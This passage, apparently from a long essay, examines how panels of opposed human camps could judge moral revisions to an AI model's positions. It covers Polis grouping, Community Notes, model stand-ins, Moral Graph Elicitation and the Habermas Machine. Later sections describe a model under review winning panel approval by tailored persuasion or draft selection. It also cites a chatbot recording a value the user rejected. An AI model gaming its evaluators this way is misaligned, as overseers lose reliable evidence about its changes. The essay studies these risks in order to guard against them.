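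It is hard to know how many groups to name. Konya and colleagues found that if they also divided people by age, gender, religiosity and so on, low support in a single subgroup could rule out a statement that had support on both sides of the main divide. That low support might be a prediction error, because participants vote on only a sample of statements and software predicts their other votes. The researchers therefore added a second list of statements, chosen by a version of the Community Notes method, and held a final vote on the resulting texts, without predicted votes.

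Small camps can cause a popular revision to fail even when every vote is real. Suppose that 60% of people in every part of the population prefer a revision, and that an organiser draws 200 judges. With two camps of 100, both will show a majority about 95% of the time. With ten camps of 20, all ten will do so only about 6% of the time. Agreement among ten camps is stronger evidence than agreement between two, but a panel of 200 split into ten camps would reject nearly every revision with this level of support.

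### Camps learned from votes

An organiser can instead identify the camps from the judges' answers. The best-documented example is Polis, an open-source tool that governments in Taiwan, Finland and elsewhere have used for public consultations. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements shown one at a time, and they can add their own. Polis forms the groups from the votes in five steps.

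1. Polis puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Most cells stay empty because few people vote on everything. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Polis Opinion Matrix*, from the organisation that maintains the tool, the grouping involves no analysis of the statements' text.
2. A method called principal component analysis finds the two directions in which the rows differ most. Each participant becomes a point on a flat map, where people who tend to agree lie close together.
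3. A method called k-means divides the points into groups. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until little changes. As *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) explains, Polis first makes up to 100 small clusters for its live display, and then looks for a division into two to five larger groups.
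4. To choose between two, three, four and five, Polis computes a silhouette score. For each point, this compares the average distance *a* to its own group with the average distance *b* to the nearest other group, as (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two. A point at distance 1 from its own group and 4 from the next scores 0.75, and a point equally far from both scores 0. The number of groups with the highest average wins, subject to some smoothing so that it does not jump about.
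5. As new votes arrive, Polis repeats the calculation, starting from the previous result.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to know the camps beforehand. In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues write that "participants themselves define the dimensions of the conversation". In the hospital case, votes might reveal a camp that would shield only very old patients. Few organisers would have thought to invite this camp, which would cut across the two they did think of.

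The results are less solid than the maps suggest. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations and could not reproduce the reported groups from the exported votes. For 112 of them, he recomputed the number of groups from the final votes alone, without the chain of earlier results. He found the same number as Polis in only 70 conversations, more in 33 and fewer in nine. He claims only that the same votes support both numbers, not that his are better.

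Polis's search for the number of groups also starts at two, so it can divide a population that has no real camps. This is a small fault in a consultation, but the cross-camp test depends on the two groups being opposed camps.

Participants define the dimensions only within limits that other people set. In a typical conversation, the organisers wrote 23 statements before it opened, and moderators rejected nearly half of the statements that participants submitted. Polis also controls which statements people see, and is designed to give more weight both to those that separate the groups and to those that win agreement. After ten votes, a statement that everyone accepted has 121 times the weight of one that everyone rejected, if they separate the groups equally well. A programming error switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026, so two similar conversations from different years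 may have produced different maps for that reason alone. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, says there has been virtually no research on which algorithms such platforms should use.

The method has a further problem only when it is used to test revisions. Polis uses the same votes to sort people into groups and to find what the groups agree on. If the revision were one of the statements, people's votes on it would help determine who belonged to which camp.

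The Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, suggests a way round most of these problems. Its *Opinion Group* says that there is no one right way to detect opinion groups, and that organisers could define them by responses to a hand-picked set of statements. For the cross-camp test, this probably works better than either pure method. The organiser would write perhaps 30 statements about telling patients the truth, have reviewers from both suspected camps check the wording, and ask every judge to answer all of them. He would run the grouping once, check it on the statements he held back, publish the code and freeze the result. Thirty is realistic because in the Polis conversations with a short list, the median participant answered 93% of the statements available, casting 33 votes in under four minutes. Where the list kept growing, the median participant answered 15%.

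The organiser still has a good deal of power because he chooses the statements, but he has to choose them in public and before he knows the result.

### More than one line of disagreement

A single pair of camps may still be too few, however well an organiser has chosen them. The best evidence comes from Community Notes, the system on X that publishes a correction beneath a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. To work out who usually disagrees, the system places every rater and note on a single line. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings by 1.07 million raters, giving each rater and note a position on each of two lines.

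A model with more parameters will always fit its own data better, so the researchers hid 2% of the ratings and tried to predict them. Ratings run from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful". On a later, smaller release of the data, the typical error was 0.377 with no line, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. The second line helped a good deal, but the third hardly helped. When the researchers shuffled the ratings at random, a second line still accounted for half of the variation between notes, but it no longer improved the predictions. An organiser choosing camps has the same problem, because some division will always turn up and he can test whether it is real only on answers he held back.

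They also checked whether the second line only reflected what a note was about. They estimated raters' positions without the notes on COVID or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict how the same people rated notes on those subjects. Raters' positions on the second line reduced the prediction error by 0.064 for COVID and 0.070 for Ukraine, more than their positions on the first line did. So a second difference between raters carries over from one subject to another.

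Andreou and Sirivianos read the first line as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. The second label is a guess based on the topics at the extremes of that line. Nobody asked the raters whom they trust, and part of the pattern may reflect region or language, so the difference that carried over to COVID and Ukraine may not be exactly trust in institutions.

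A note's position on the second line is related to whether X publishes it. Andreou and Sirivianos took the fifth of notes that divided raters least by politics and looked at those with at least 100 ratings. X had published 71.5% of the notes nearest the middle of the second line, but only 11.7% of those furthest from it. Left and right rate the furthest notes much alike, but people at opposite ends of the second line do not. This doesn't show that X was wrong to hold these notes back, because a model with two lines also rates them as less helpful overall and would not publish them under the current rule either. Some may simply be worse notes. But the model with one line doesn't show why they were rated low. It records each as mildly unpopular, when in fact people at one end of the second line found it helpful.

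A moral panel can let a revision through because of the same blindness. For example, a panel might have 100 judges, half on the left and half on the right, with 35 secular and 15 religious judges on each side. Four in five secular judges prefer "always tell" to the baseline, compared with one in five religious judges.

| Group | Judges | Prefer "always tell" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 50 | 31 | 62% |
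| Right | 50 | 31 | 62% |
| Secular | 70 | 56 | 80% |
| Religious | 30 | 6 | 20% |

The revision passes comfortably when the votes are grouped by politics but fails badly when the same votes are grouped by religion. If the model had been drifting toward secular custom, a panel drawn from the left and the right would have approved every step.

Divisions of politics, religion, culture and generation cut across one another, and which of them matters depends on the subject. In the Community Notes data, notes on immigration, elections and guns divide raters almost purely along the first line, while notes on Ukraine and on Israel and Gaza spread out about as much on the second line as on the first. Moral questions are probably no simpler. Whether to tell a dying mother the truth may divide the old from the young, while assisted suicide may divide the devout from everyone else. An organiser who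 uses the same two camps for every revision in a loop will therefore test some revisions with the wrong camps.

Covering every combination takes many judges. Four divides with two sides each make 16 groups, so a panel of 320 would have only 20 judges in each. Requiring a majority on each side of each divide takes fewer, because it makes only eight overlapping groups, of about 160 each if the sides are even. However, this misses objections confined to one combination, such as elderly religious people in a particular country. The organiser could instead average over every possible way of splitting the panel, which avoids having to name the divides. The organiser can also drop any divides that the sorting questions show make no difference to the subject.

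Some divides don't produce camps. Among raters with at least 50 ratings, positions on the political line fell into two clusters, but positions on the second line formed a continuous spread. If an organiser splits such a spread in the middle, judges who are nearly alike end up on opposite sides. Leaving out the middle third makes the opposition clearer and probably makes a pass better evidence. But patients and relatives in the middle are also subject to the hospital's policy, so an organiser who wants legitimacy has a good reason to keep them.

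### Panels from several countries

When organisers recruit in more than one country, they are most often trying to cover the cultural divide. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, presented at a conference in 2026, Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. They aimed for a balance of gender, age, politics, ethnicity and country. Each person read five chatbot replies to prompts about gender and rated them on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness. The researchers translated the material into German by machine, and a native speaker checked it.

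Their participants judged a chatbot's manners, not its moral positions, so the results carry over only in part. Still, the groups that disagreed varied with the question. Men found the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives found them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants found them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Helpfulness ratings differed clearly only by age, with people in their fifties giving lower ratings than young people. The analysis also included country, but Ali and colleagues single out the effects of gender, politics, ethnicity and age. Dividing these participants into American and German camps would have missed the main disagreements.

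The demographic groups were also not camps in the sense the test needs, because people in the same group often gave different answers about toxicity. Ali and colleagues measured agreement within each group on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the values ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

Ali and colleagues cite a larger panel, a 2025 study by Zhang and others with 15,000 participants in five countries, about 14 times as many people as their own. But a large panel can still leave out whole groups. A panel from an online platform excludes people without internet access, and probably includes few people who are too poor or too busy to spend time on surveys. Ali and colleagues' panel also excludes anyone who reads neither English nor German well, such as a Turkish-speaking widow in Berlin whose family may well have had to decide what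 to tell her husband. Recruiting by country tends to reach each country's dominant culture, which leaves the customs of its minorities out of both camps.

Money alone is not always enough to recruit a representative sample. Konya and colleagues worked only with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, but they also describe the obstacles to representing the two populations more generally. No nationally representative online panel exists for the West Bank and Gaza, and limits on movement, poor internet access, fear of surveillance and distrust of international projects all make people less willing or able to take part. For future work, they suggest holding the online discussion with a varied group, then putting the final vote to a proper sample by telephone and in person, including people in villages and refugee camps. This split also makes sense for the cross-camp test, because writing good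 sorting questions takes talkative volunteers, while the vote on the revision should represent each camp as a whole.

Language can also affect, more subtly, which camp people are placed in. In the joint Israeli-Palestinian dialogue, everyone could read and write in Hebrew, Palestinian Arabic or English. Software translated the statements during the live session, and native speakers corrected the important texts. The organisers also ran small trials of ways to have a language model summarise each group's views. Native speakers who did not know how the summaries had been made always preferred those written from instructions in their own language. If wording matters that much for a summary, it probably matters for a question about whether a family may "protect" or "deceive" a dying relative. Two translations of the same sorting question could therefore place similar people in different camps.

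Community Notes shows what happens when a group is too small. Greek notes are published less often than average, at 7.8% against 10.9%. Andreou and Sirivianos attribute most of the gap to a shortage of raters. The typical Greek note gets 19 ratings, about half the usual number, and the gap disappears once they account for this, so the rule itself treats Greek notes fairly. The remedy is to recruit more raters. Andreou and Sirivianos warn against lowering the publication threshold for small communities, where a coordinated group could most easily take over.

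### Language models as stand-ins

Recruiting all these people is slow and expensive, so organisers will be tempted to have language models answer for the camps instead. A model can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon, in most languages, and in the role of a person of any age or creed. Its answers may or may not resemble those of the people it stands in for.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, for example by refusing to pay for a brother's studies. Each dilemma came with about 32 verdicts from forum users. Because models may have seen the posts in training, the researchers had a model retell each one in neutral terms and kept only the few retellings that no longer resembled forum posts. They then asked ten models for the same number of verdicts on each dilemma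 and compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts among people and among models.

The best single models, from OpenAI, missed the human share by 25 percentage points on average. They did well where people nearly all agreed, but where people were evenly split the gap rose to about 34 points, which means a model typically gave the same verdict about 84% of the time. Such models are poorly suited to the cross-camp test, which depends on hearing from people who disagree, because a panel of them would tend to report near-unanimity on the questions that divide real camps.

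Assigning roles did not help much. Russo and colleagues told models to answer as a forum member of a given age and gender, or with a political leaning inferred from where users had posted. The models' answers were about as far from the human ones as those of the Claude models, 28 points off, and further than those of OpenAI's models without any role. The test compared the mix of all answers, not whether a model told to be conservative answers as conservatives do, so roles may work better for one camp at a time. The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 82% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for people's ten most common.

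When the researchers told the models which values people usually invoke on a given topic, the match with human verdicts improved by 64%. But this required collecting people's reasons first, and the resulting profiles describe the values invoked on each topic, not those of each camp. Ali and colleagues went further and retrained models on ratings from one social group at a time. This changed the models' behavior, but the differences between versions trained on ratings from liberals and conservatives, White and Black participants, and women and men were only three to five percentage points.

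Using several models as judges probably adds little independence, because their errors largely coincide. Russo and colleagues tried a council in which all their models took turns, and it missed the human share by 22 points instead of 25. If ten models were each 25 points off and their errors were independent, averaging them should have cut the miss to about 8 points. By the earlier formula for the effective number of judges, a fall to only 22 implies a correlation of roughly 0.75. This is probably too high, because the weaker models were more than 25 points off, but even if a typical model missed by 30 points, the correlation would be about 0.5. Ten models would then count as fewer than two independent judges. Noise in the human figures explains only a small part of the shared error, although 32 verdicts can be nine points off by chance.

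Ali and colleagues report a similar finding by Zhang and others, that 21 leading models varied much less in their preferences than people across the five countries did. Most of the models in both studies are older than the ones people use today, and newer ones may imitate a wider range of opinion. Even so, a model judge may have been trained on much the same text as the model whose revision it is judging. If that text favored telling patients everything, a model playing the shielding camp may rate "always tell" as more reasonable than the people it is meant to represent would.

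Models can still save human judges some work before the panel meets. They match people's judgments best where people agree, so they could filter out revisions that nearly everyone would reject. They could also flag sorting questions that both camps are likely to answer the same way. But an organiser will have to ask the families who shield their relatives whether they prefer "ask the patient first".

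## Putting a revision to the judges

An organiser who has found two opposed camps of real people still has to decide what to show them and what to ask. In the hospital case, each judge reads "leave it to the doctor" and "ask the patient first" and says which is better, but the result can depend on the form of the text, the wording of the question and what the judges know about the author. Some of these choices also change what it means for both camps to accept a revision.

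### A case, a principle or a document

A reply to one person is the simplest thing to judge. The judges read the son's message about his dying mother and two possible answers to it. People in opposed camps probably agree more often about such cases than about principles, as Jonsen and Toulmin saw on the American research commission. But a pass covers only this son and this mother. If the patient were 45 with young children, the shielding camp might vote differently. To approve a policy this way, the organiser needs a pass on a range of cases, and someone other than the model should choose them.

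A principle such as "ask the patient first how much she wants to know" covers every case, but each judge imagines her own examples. One may picture an alert retired teacher and another a frightened woman of 90, so both can approve the principle and then disagree about the next patient.

Judging a whole document raises a different problem, because a camp may approve it despite disliking part of it. Suppose new guidelines require staff to tell any patient who asks, whatever her family wants, but no longer let them raise the subject with patients over 80 who do not ask. The right-to-know camp likes the first change very much and mildly dislikes the second, while the shielding camp likes the second very much and mildly dislikes the first. Both camps may then judge the new guidelines better than the old ones, although either change would fail if the organiser put it to them alone. Their agreement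 may reflect a fair compromise, which is a reason to call the guidelines legitimate, but it is weak evidence of moral improvement because each change looks like a mistake to one of the camps. Where changes can stand alone, the organiser should put them to the judges one at a time.

### Better, acceptable or tolerable

The rule is to ask whether each camp judges the revision better than the baseline. An organiser could instead ask an easier question, such as whether each camp finds the revision acceptable or tolerable. Suppose the typical member of each camp scores the four policies out of ten as below (the scores are invented). Suppose also that this member calls a policy acceptable if it scores at least 5 and tolerable if it scores at least 3.

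| Policy | Right-to-know camp | Shielding camp | Both find it better? | Both find it acceptable? | Both find it tolerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it to the doctor (baseline) | 4 | 6 | – | No | Yes |
| Always tell | 9 | 2 | No | No | No |
| Ask the patient first | 7 | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tell the family first unless the patient has objected | 3 | 9 | No | No | Yes |

No revision passes if the judges from both camps must call it "better". If they only have to call it "acceptable", "ask the patient first" passes, although the shielding camp would rather keep the old policy. If "tolerable" is enough, a policy passes even though the right-to-know camp considers it worse than the one it already dislikes.

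Only the first question supports the claim that both camps see an improvement. Asking whether a policy is "acceptable" suits an organiser who wants legitimacy, and the answer is useful to him here because the old policy was unacceptable to one camp and the new one is acceptable to both. But in a revision loop, acceptability doesn't show which way to revise. The model could move from one acceptable position to another and back without either camp thinking the model's advice had improved.

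Researchers also need to tell judges what "better" means. A judge may prefer a policy because it would suit her own mother or because she thinks it is right for patients in general, and the question should make clear which is meant. Researchers should not ask how well the position is argued, because judges can give high marks to a good case for something they reject.

The judges also need a way to say that they see no real difference. Suppose 35% of a camp prefer the revision, 25% prefer the baseline and 40% have no preference. If the organiser forces a choice and the indifferent judges split evenly, the revision gets 55% and passes in a camp where only 35% preferred it.

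### Who wrote it, and which text comes first

Judges who know that an AI wrote one of the texts may vote on their opinion of AI instead of on the text. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI tools for public deliberation, describes a study in which people were less willing to take part when AI ran the discussion, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The study did not test how people judge AI-written texts. Still, if sceptics are more common in the shielding camp, a label saying "revised by AI" could make a good revision fail there. A label saying "current policy" is just as risky, because some people trust whatever is already in place.

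So the judges should see two unlabelled texts. This fits poorly with the legitimacy reading, since patients and relatives surely have a claim to know that a model wrote the advice they must live with. The organiser can keep the vote blind and still tell them by collecting the vote first, then revealing the author and asking whether the judges stand by their answer.

Order also matters, and even a small effect can change a result. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) warn in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* that methods for learning people's moral preferences often assume that the order of questions makes no difference, which research in moral psychology gives reason to doubt. If 47% of a camp prefer the revision, but one judge in ten picks whichever text comes first regardless of preference, showing the revision first to everybody produces a majority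 of 52% for it. Showing it first to a random half of the judges brings the figure back to about 47%.

### With or without arguments

Judges who see only the two texts will vote from what they already believe. That keeps the camps' verdicts fairly independent, but a judge may miss something important, such as how often patients already suspect that they are dying. Judges who also read arguments may notice more, and Goldman counts approval as real evidence when it comes from someone who has weighed the other side's reasons. But everyone has then read the same text. If its author left out the best objection, both camps may overlook it, which makes their two approvals closer to a single piece of evidence.

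Of the two best-documented procedures for asking divided groups to judge moral or political texts, one puts the reasoning into a story and the other gives people only a statement drawn from the group's own opinions.

### Asking whether a change is wiser

The first procedure, Moral Graph Elicitation, comes closest to a working test of moral change. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe it in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* With funding from OpenAI, their Meaning Alignment Institute tried it on 500 Americans who matched the country's mix of ages, sexes and political affiliations.

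Each participant picked one of three questions that a chatbot might receive. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do; in another, a parent cannot get a ten-year-old to do his homework; in the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters carried at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The participant then told a GPT-4 interviewer what an AI should consider in its reply. If the answer was a slogan, the interviewer asked about a time when the participant had lived by it, or asked them to name someone they admired and say what that person would pay attention to.

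From the conversation it wrote a "values card" with a title, a one-line summary and a list of things to attend to. Participants could edit the card until it fitted, and 97% of them ended up with one. The format follows the philosopher Charles Taylor, who saw values as criteria for choosing that matter to people in themselves and not merely as a means to something else. Software then merged cards that described the same value, which left 85 cards.

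Participants then voted on moral change. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who used to act on one card and now act on another. In one, a parent who used to instil discipline realises that he wanted his child to feel a sense of achievement, and that encouraging the child's curiosity does this better. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. A person counts as wiser if, having learned to choose by the new value, they no longer need the old one, because the new value makes clear what was important in the old one or balances it against something else.

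The hospital's judges could answer the same kind of question. They might read about a nurse who used to leave the news to the doctor to spare her patients. She now asks them first, because she has found that silence frightens many of them. A judge who would never tell her own mother such news could still say that the nurse had learned something.

The votes became a graph, in which an arrow from one card to another means that most voters thought the move made a person wiser in a given context, such as advising someone in distress. According to *OpenAI x DFT*, the team's report on the first run, the team threw out an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were widely scattered. Of 71 candidate arrows with enough votes, only two failed because people disagreed about the direction. The published graph has 100 arrows. To find the winning values,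 Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages, in which an arrow counts for more if other arrows point to the card it starts from.

The results across party lines are encouraging, though the report's text gives no vote counts by party. Republicans and Democrats brought somewhat different values to the interview, but the team found many cases where a Republican and a Democrat had voted for different cards and both then judged a third card wiser than their own. Participants of both parties agreed, for example, that an AI should help a confused person work through her confusion and not just tell her to follow her intuition.

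The rule for drawing an arrow also ignores party. The team considered bridging formulas unnecessary because an arrow already requires that few people object. This is reasonable with two parties of equal size, since if a tenth of all voters object, they can make up at most a fifth of either party. But it fails with a small camp, because if the camp makes up a tenth of the panel, the tenth who object could be all of its members.

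People liked the process. About 75% gained respect for the other participants, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place in the graph. An appendix describes the 89% as endorsing the winning value ahead of their own, a stronger claim than the question in the main text supports. The team also ran two Polis consultations with 300 Americans each, and those participants gave lower ratings on every question about legitimacy.

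Klingefjord and colleagues had another reason to avoid bridging. They argue that people's values improve as they meet new situations, and that looking only for what diverse people already share would mean choosing "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". Their evidence is a card called "Informed Autonomy", which women who had faced a decision about abortion produced more often than any other. As more people took part, the card's rank rose under PageRank but fell slightly in a count of direct votes.

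The main weakness is the stories. The instructions told GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how far a convincing story can sway the vote. An obvious control would be to give half the judges the same story in reverse, with a parent who moves from curiosity to discipline and is glad of it. If they call that change wiser too, they are rating the storytelling. The sample was also entirely American, and nobody in the study saw how a model trained on the graph would behave. Participants agreed about what an AI should attend to when a girl asks about abortion, which is a much narrower agreement than one about abortion itself.

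The team planned a second graph with 100 questions and participants from around the world. When the paper was written, they had begun training a model on a larger graph but did not yet know whether users would prefer it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which sets out a broader programme for aligning both AI systems and institutions, later used the method as a leading example of how to collect values while filtering out slogans.

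### Statements written to win endorsement

The second procedure, the Habermas Machine, begins with a group's disagreement and writes a text for the group to approve. Google DeepMind built it and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of it with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

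People took part in groups of about five but never spoke to one another. Each wrote a short opinion in private. One language model drafted 16 candidate statements for the group, and a second used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as in an election and returned the winner. In the experiments it did this several times, so that the participants themselves could rate and rank the winning statements. They then wrote criticisms of the favourite, the system produced revised statements, and they voted again. Finally they chose between the best first draft and the best revision.

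To compare the machine with people, the researchers added a sixth person to each of 75 groups to act as mediator and offered a generous bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, and the odds that they would endorse it more strongly were about a third higher. The machine wrote longer statements, and length raised the ratings, but its lead in endorsement remained after the researchers adjusted for length. But the mediators were not professionals and wrote only one draft.

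The final choice between draft and revision resembles a cross-camp test, since members of a divided group compare an old text with a new one. In three samples, between 64% and 68% preferred the revision. People might have favoured it merely because it came later and they had worked on it, so the team ran another experiment in which some of the second-round statements ignored the criticisms. Participants ranked the statements that used the criticisms higher than those that ignored them.

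Even so, a pooled figure of 68% cannot show that both sides preferred the revision. In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average, so the figure would be the same if 96% of the majority and nobody in the minority preferred it. That split is unlikely, because the revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of 36%, more than their 29% share of members. But an organiser would have to report the two sides separately to know whether both preferred the revision.

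The process also changed what people thought. In the first sample, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in other groups that only read and rated one another's opinions. The larger side grew more often (in 29% to 32% of discussions) than the smaller side (20% to 26%). Less division may be the whole point of a citizens' assembly, but it is a problem for the cross-camp test, because the camps' joint approval is weaker evidence once they are less opposed. The organiser should therefore collect the votes on a revision before any discussion of this kind.

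The team repeated the experiment with a representative UK sample of 200 people and again found strong endorsement and less division. No independent replication seems to have appeared. Most of the published criticism concerns the machine's purpose. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* calls the findings statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several objections. Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, so optimising for it may work against people reasoning for themselves. Palomo Hernández points out that the choice of target, training data and voting rule each builds in an idea of what deliberation should achieve.

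The machine doesn't check facts either, so a group with ill-informed opinions may get an ill-informed statement. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine gives participants no information, on the presumption that they already have it. *Habermolt* (2026) automates more of the process by letting AI representatives deliberate for people who lack the time. For a moral panel, this would bring back the problem of model judges that don't answer as their camps do.

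Tessler and his co-authors also raise the possibility that people endorse a group statement because they think the process was fair, even when the statement does not match their own view. A judge in the shielding camp might accept "ask the patient first" for this reason. Her vote would then count toward legitimacy, but it would be weak evidence that she thinks the policy is better.

### Wording that each camp reads its own way

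A model can win approval from both camps by writing something that hardly anyone could reject. Klingefjord and colleagues give examples from an earlier project, in which Anthropic researchers used Polis to collect principles for a chatbot. One statement with broad support was "The AI should always do the right thing". Both camps would approve a hospital policy of "treating every patient with honesty and compassion" just as readily. They would approve such wording whatever policy lay behind it, so a pass would have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

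Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, see the same danger in their own system, which might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance" if it had to win endorsement from very large groups. Blandness isn't inevitable, since in their tests with small groups, outside raters found the system's statements more informative than the human mediators'. But the temptation to be bland grows as the panel becomes more varied, and the cross-camp test calls for a varied panel.

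Wording that sounds like a definite policy can also hide a disagreement, as some terms in the Cairo population document may have done. Suppose the model proposes "respect the patient's wishes about bad news". The right-to-know camp takes this to mean that somebody must ask her, while the shielding camp takes it to mean that her children, who know her, will say what she would want. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) point out that a user and a model can talk past each other in the same way when both use the word "fairness".

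Moral Graph Elicitation guards against this by making each card list what a person should attend to. "Honesty" becomes several cards, one about admitting the limits of one's evidence, another about how a listener might misunderstand, and another about speaking from the heart. This can still fail. In a transcript the researchers published, a woman who opposes abortion receives a card saying that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objects that she cannot encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow what she considers a false religion. The chatbot asks her to think only of its conversations with her. She answers, "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and it thanks her for submitting the value. The transcript shows no change to the card, so she seems to have approved a sentence she had twice rejected.

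Asking the judges to apply the text is a direct way to check whether both camps approved the same policy. After voting, each judge reads perhaps 20 new cases and says what the revised position requires in each, regardless of what she would do herself. The answers might be "tell her", "ask her", "keep quiet" and "the text leaves this open". The last answer is needed because a good policy may deliberately leave some decisions to the doctor, which is harmless as long as both camps recognize it. If most of one camp and most of the other give different answers in nine of the 20 cases, they approved two different policies. If they differ in only one or two, they have probably accepted the same one.

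The cases should come from people who have not seen the revision, and should include some on which the two camps usually disagree, such as a patient who cannot speak for herself. The organiser should also run the model on these cases, because both camps may read "ask the patient first" the same way while the model applies it by asking one vague question and moving on.

### Assent won by persuasion

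Even a clear text may win over both camps only because the model is good at changing minds. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Members of a moral panel are easier to persuade than either comparison suggests, since they have agreed to read what the model wrote.

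Persuasion that works equally well for good and bad revisions quickly weakens the evidence that agreement provides. In the earlier invented example, approval by both camps raised the chance that a revision is good from 25% to 73%. Suppose the model's prose now wins over each camp in half the cases where that camp would otherwise have said no. Camp A then accepts 90% of good revisions and 75% of bad ones, and camp B accepts 75% and 55%. Out of 2,000 revisions, about 956 pass both camps instead of 275, and the chance that a passing revision is good drops to 35%. An organiser who watched only the pass rate would think the model had become much better at finding common ground.

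A model could also tailor its arguments. In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2015) found in six studies of American political issues that an argument persuades the other side better when it appeals to that side's own moral values. Conservatives, for instance, became more open to same-sex marriage when the argument was about loyalty and patriotism than when it was about fairness. People seldom argue this way unprompted, but a model could easily do so in the hospital case. It could tell the shielding camp that a gentle question is the last protection a family can give, and tell the other camp that the same question secures the patient's rights.

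This looks a lot like the agreement for different reasons that Jonsen, Toulmin and Maritain described. But the commissioners argued from their own traditions, while here the party whose work is under review would supply each camp with a reason chosen for its effect. Both reasons may still be sound, and a camp that has never thought of asking as a form of protection may have learned something. The vote alone can't show whether the camp learned something or was won over by a sales pitch.

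The text of a revision can be persuasive even without arguments, because the model may have tried many versions and kept the one people are most likely to approve. The Habermas Machine picks the best of 16 drafts this way, and training a model on a panel's approval would strengthen this effect.

The simplest way to stop the model's wording from swaying the judges is not to show it to them. Someone else writes neutral summaries of the old and new positions, at the same length and in the same plain style, and reviewers from both camps confirm that each is accurate. If the judges will see arguments, each camp can write its own best case for and against. To measure how much the wording matters, the organiser can give a random half of each camp the model's text and the other half the summaries. If the revision passes only among those who read the model's text, it passed because of the wording.

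He can also ask the same judges again a few weeks later, without repeating the arguments. Tessler and colleagues measured changes of view only immediately after each session, so we can't tell from their figures how long those changes lasted. Since moral judgments also shift for no particular reason, he might, for comparison, have the judges vote both times on another pair of policies that nobody has argued for. If the shielding camp's support for the revision falls from 60% to 46% while its support on the comparison pair moves by two points, most of the fall probably reflects persuasion that wore off.

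It could also mean that some judges forgot a good reason, which the organiser can check by giving them the neutral summary again and taking a third vote. A delay does not remove the effect of persuasion that lasts. Judges will also have talked to their families in the meantime. Some will have dropped out, perhaps more from one camp than the other, so the organiser should compare only the people who voted both times.

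## Scoring agreement across camps

After the vote, the cross-camp test is enough for the organiser to decide on a single revision. But a revision loop may offer several candidates at once, and a pass or fail doesn't show which is best or how narrowly another one failed. A bridging score, which is high when approval comes from judges who usually disagree, shows both. Different platforms calculate it differently.

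### One vote, three winners

Suppose a new panel has 70 judges in the right-to-know camp and 30 in the shielding camp. Each judge compares three revisions, one at a time, with the baseline, "leave it to the doctor", and approves each revision she prefers to it. The votes are invented, but those for the last two revisions follow an example in *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of such scores.

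| Revision | Right-to-know camp (70) | Shielding camp (30) | Overall approval | Lowest camp | Product | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always tell | 63 (90%) | 9 (30%) | 72% | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Ask the patient first | 42 (60%) | 18 (60%) | 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Tell the family first unless the patient has objected | 30 (43%) | 30 (100%) | 60% | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

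"Always tell" scores highest on overall approval, "ask the patient first" on approval in whichever camp likes the policy least, and "tell the family first" on the product of the two camps' scores. Only "ask the patient first" has majority approval in both camps.

In the formulas below, *a* is the approval rate in the right-to-know camp, *b* is the approval rate in the shielding camp, and *w* is the right-to-know camp's share of the panel, which is 0.7 here.

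lowest-camp score = min(*a*, *b*)

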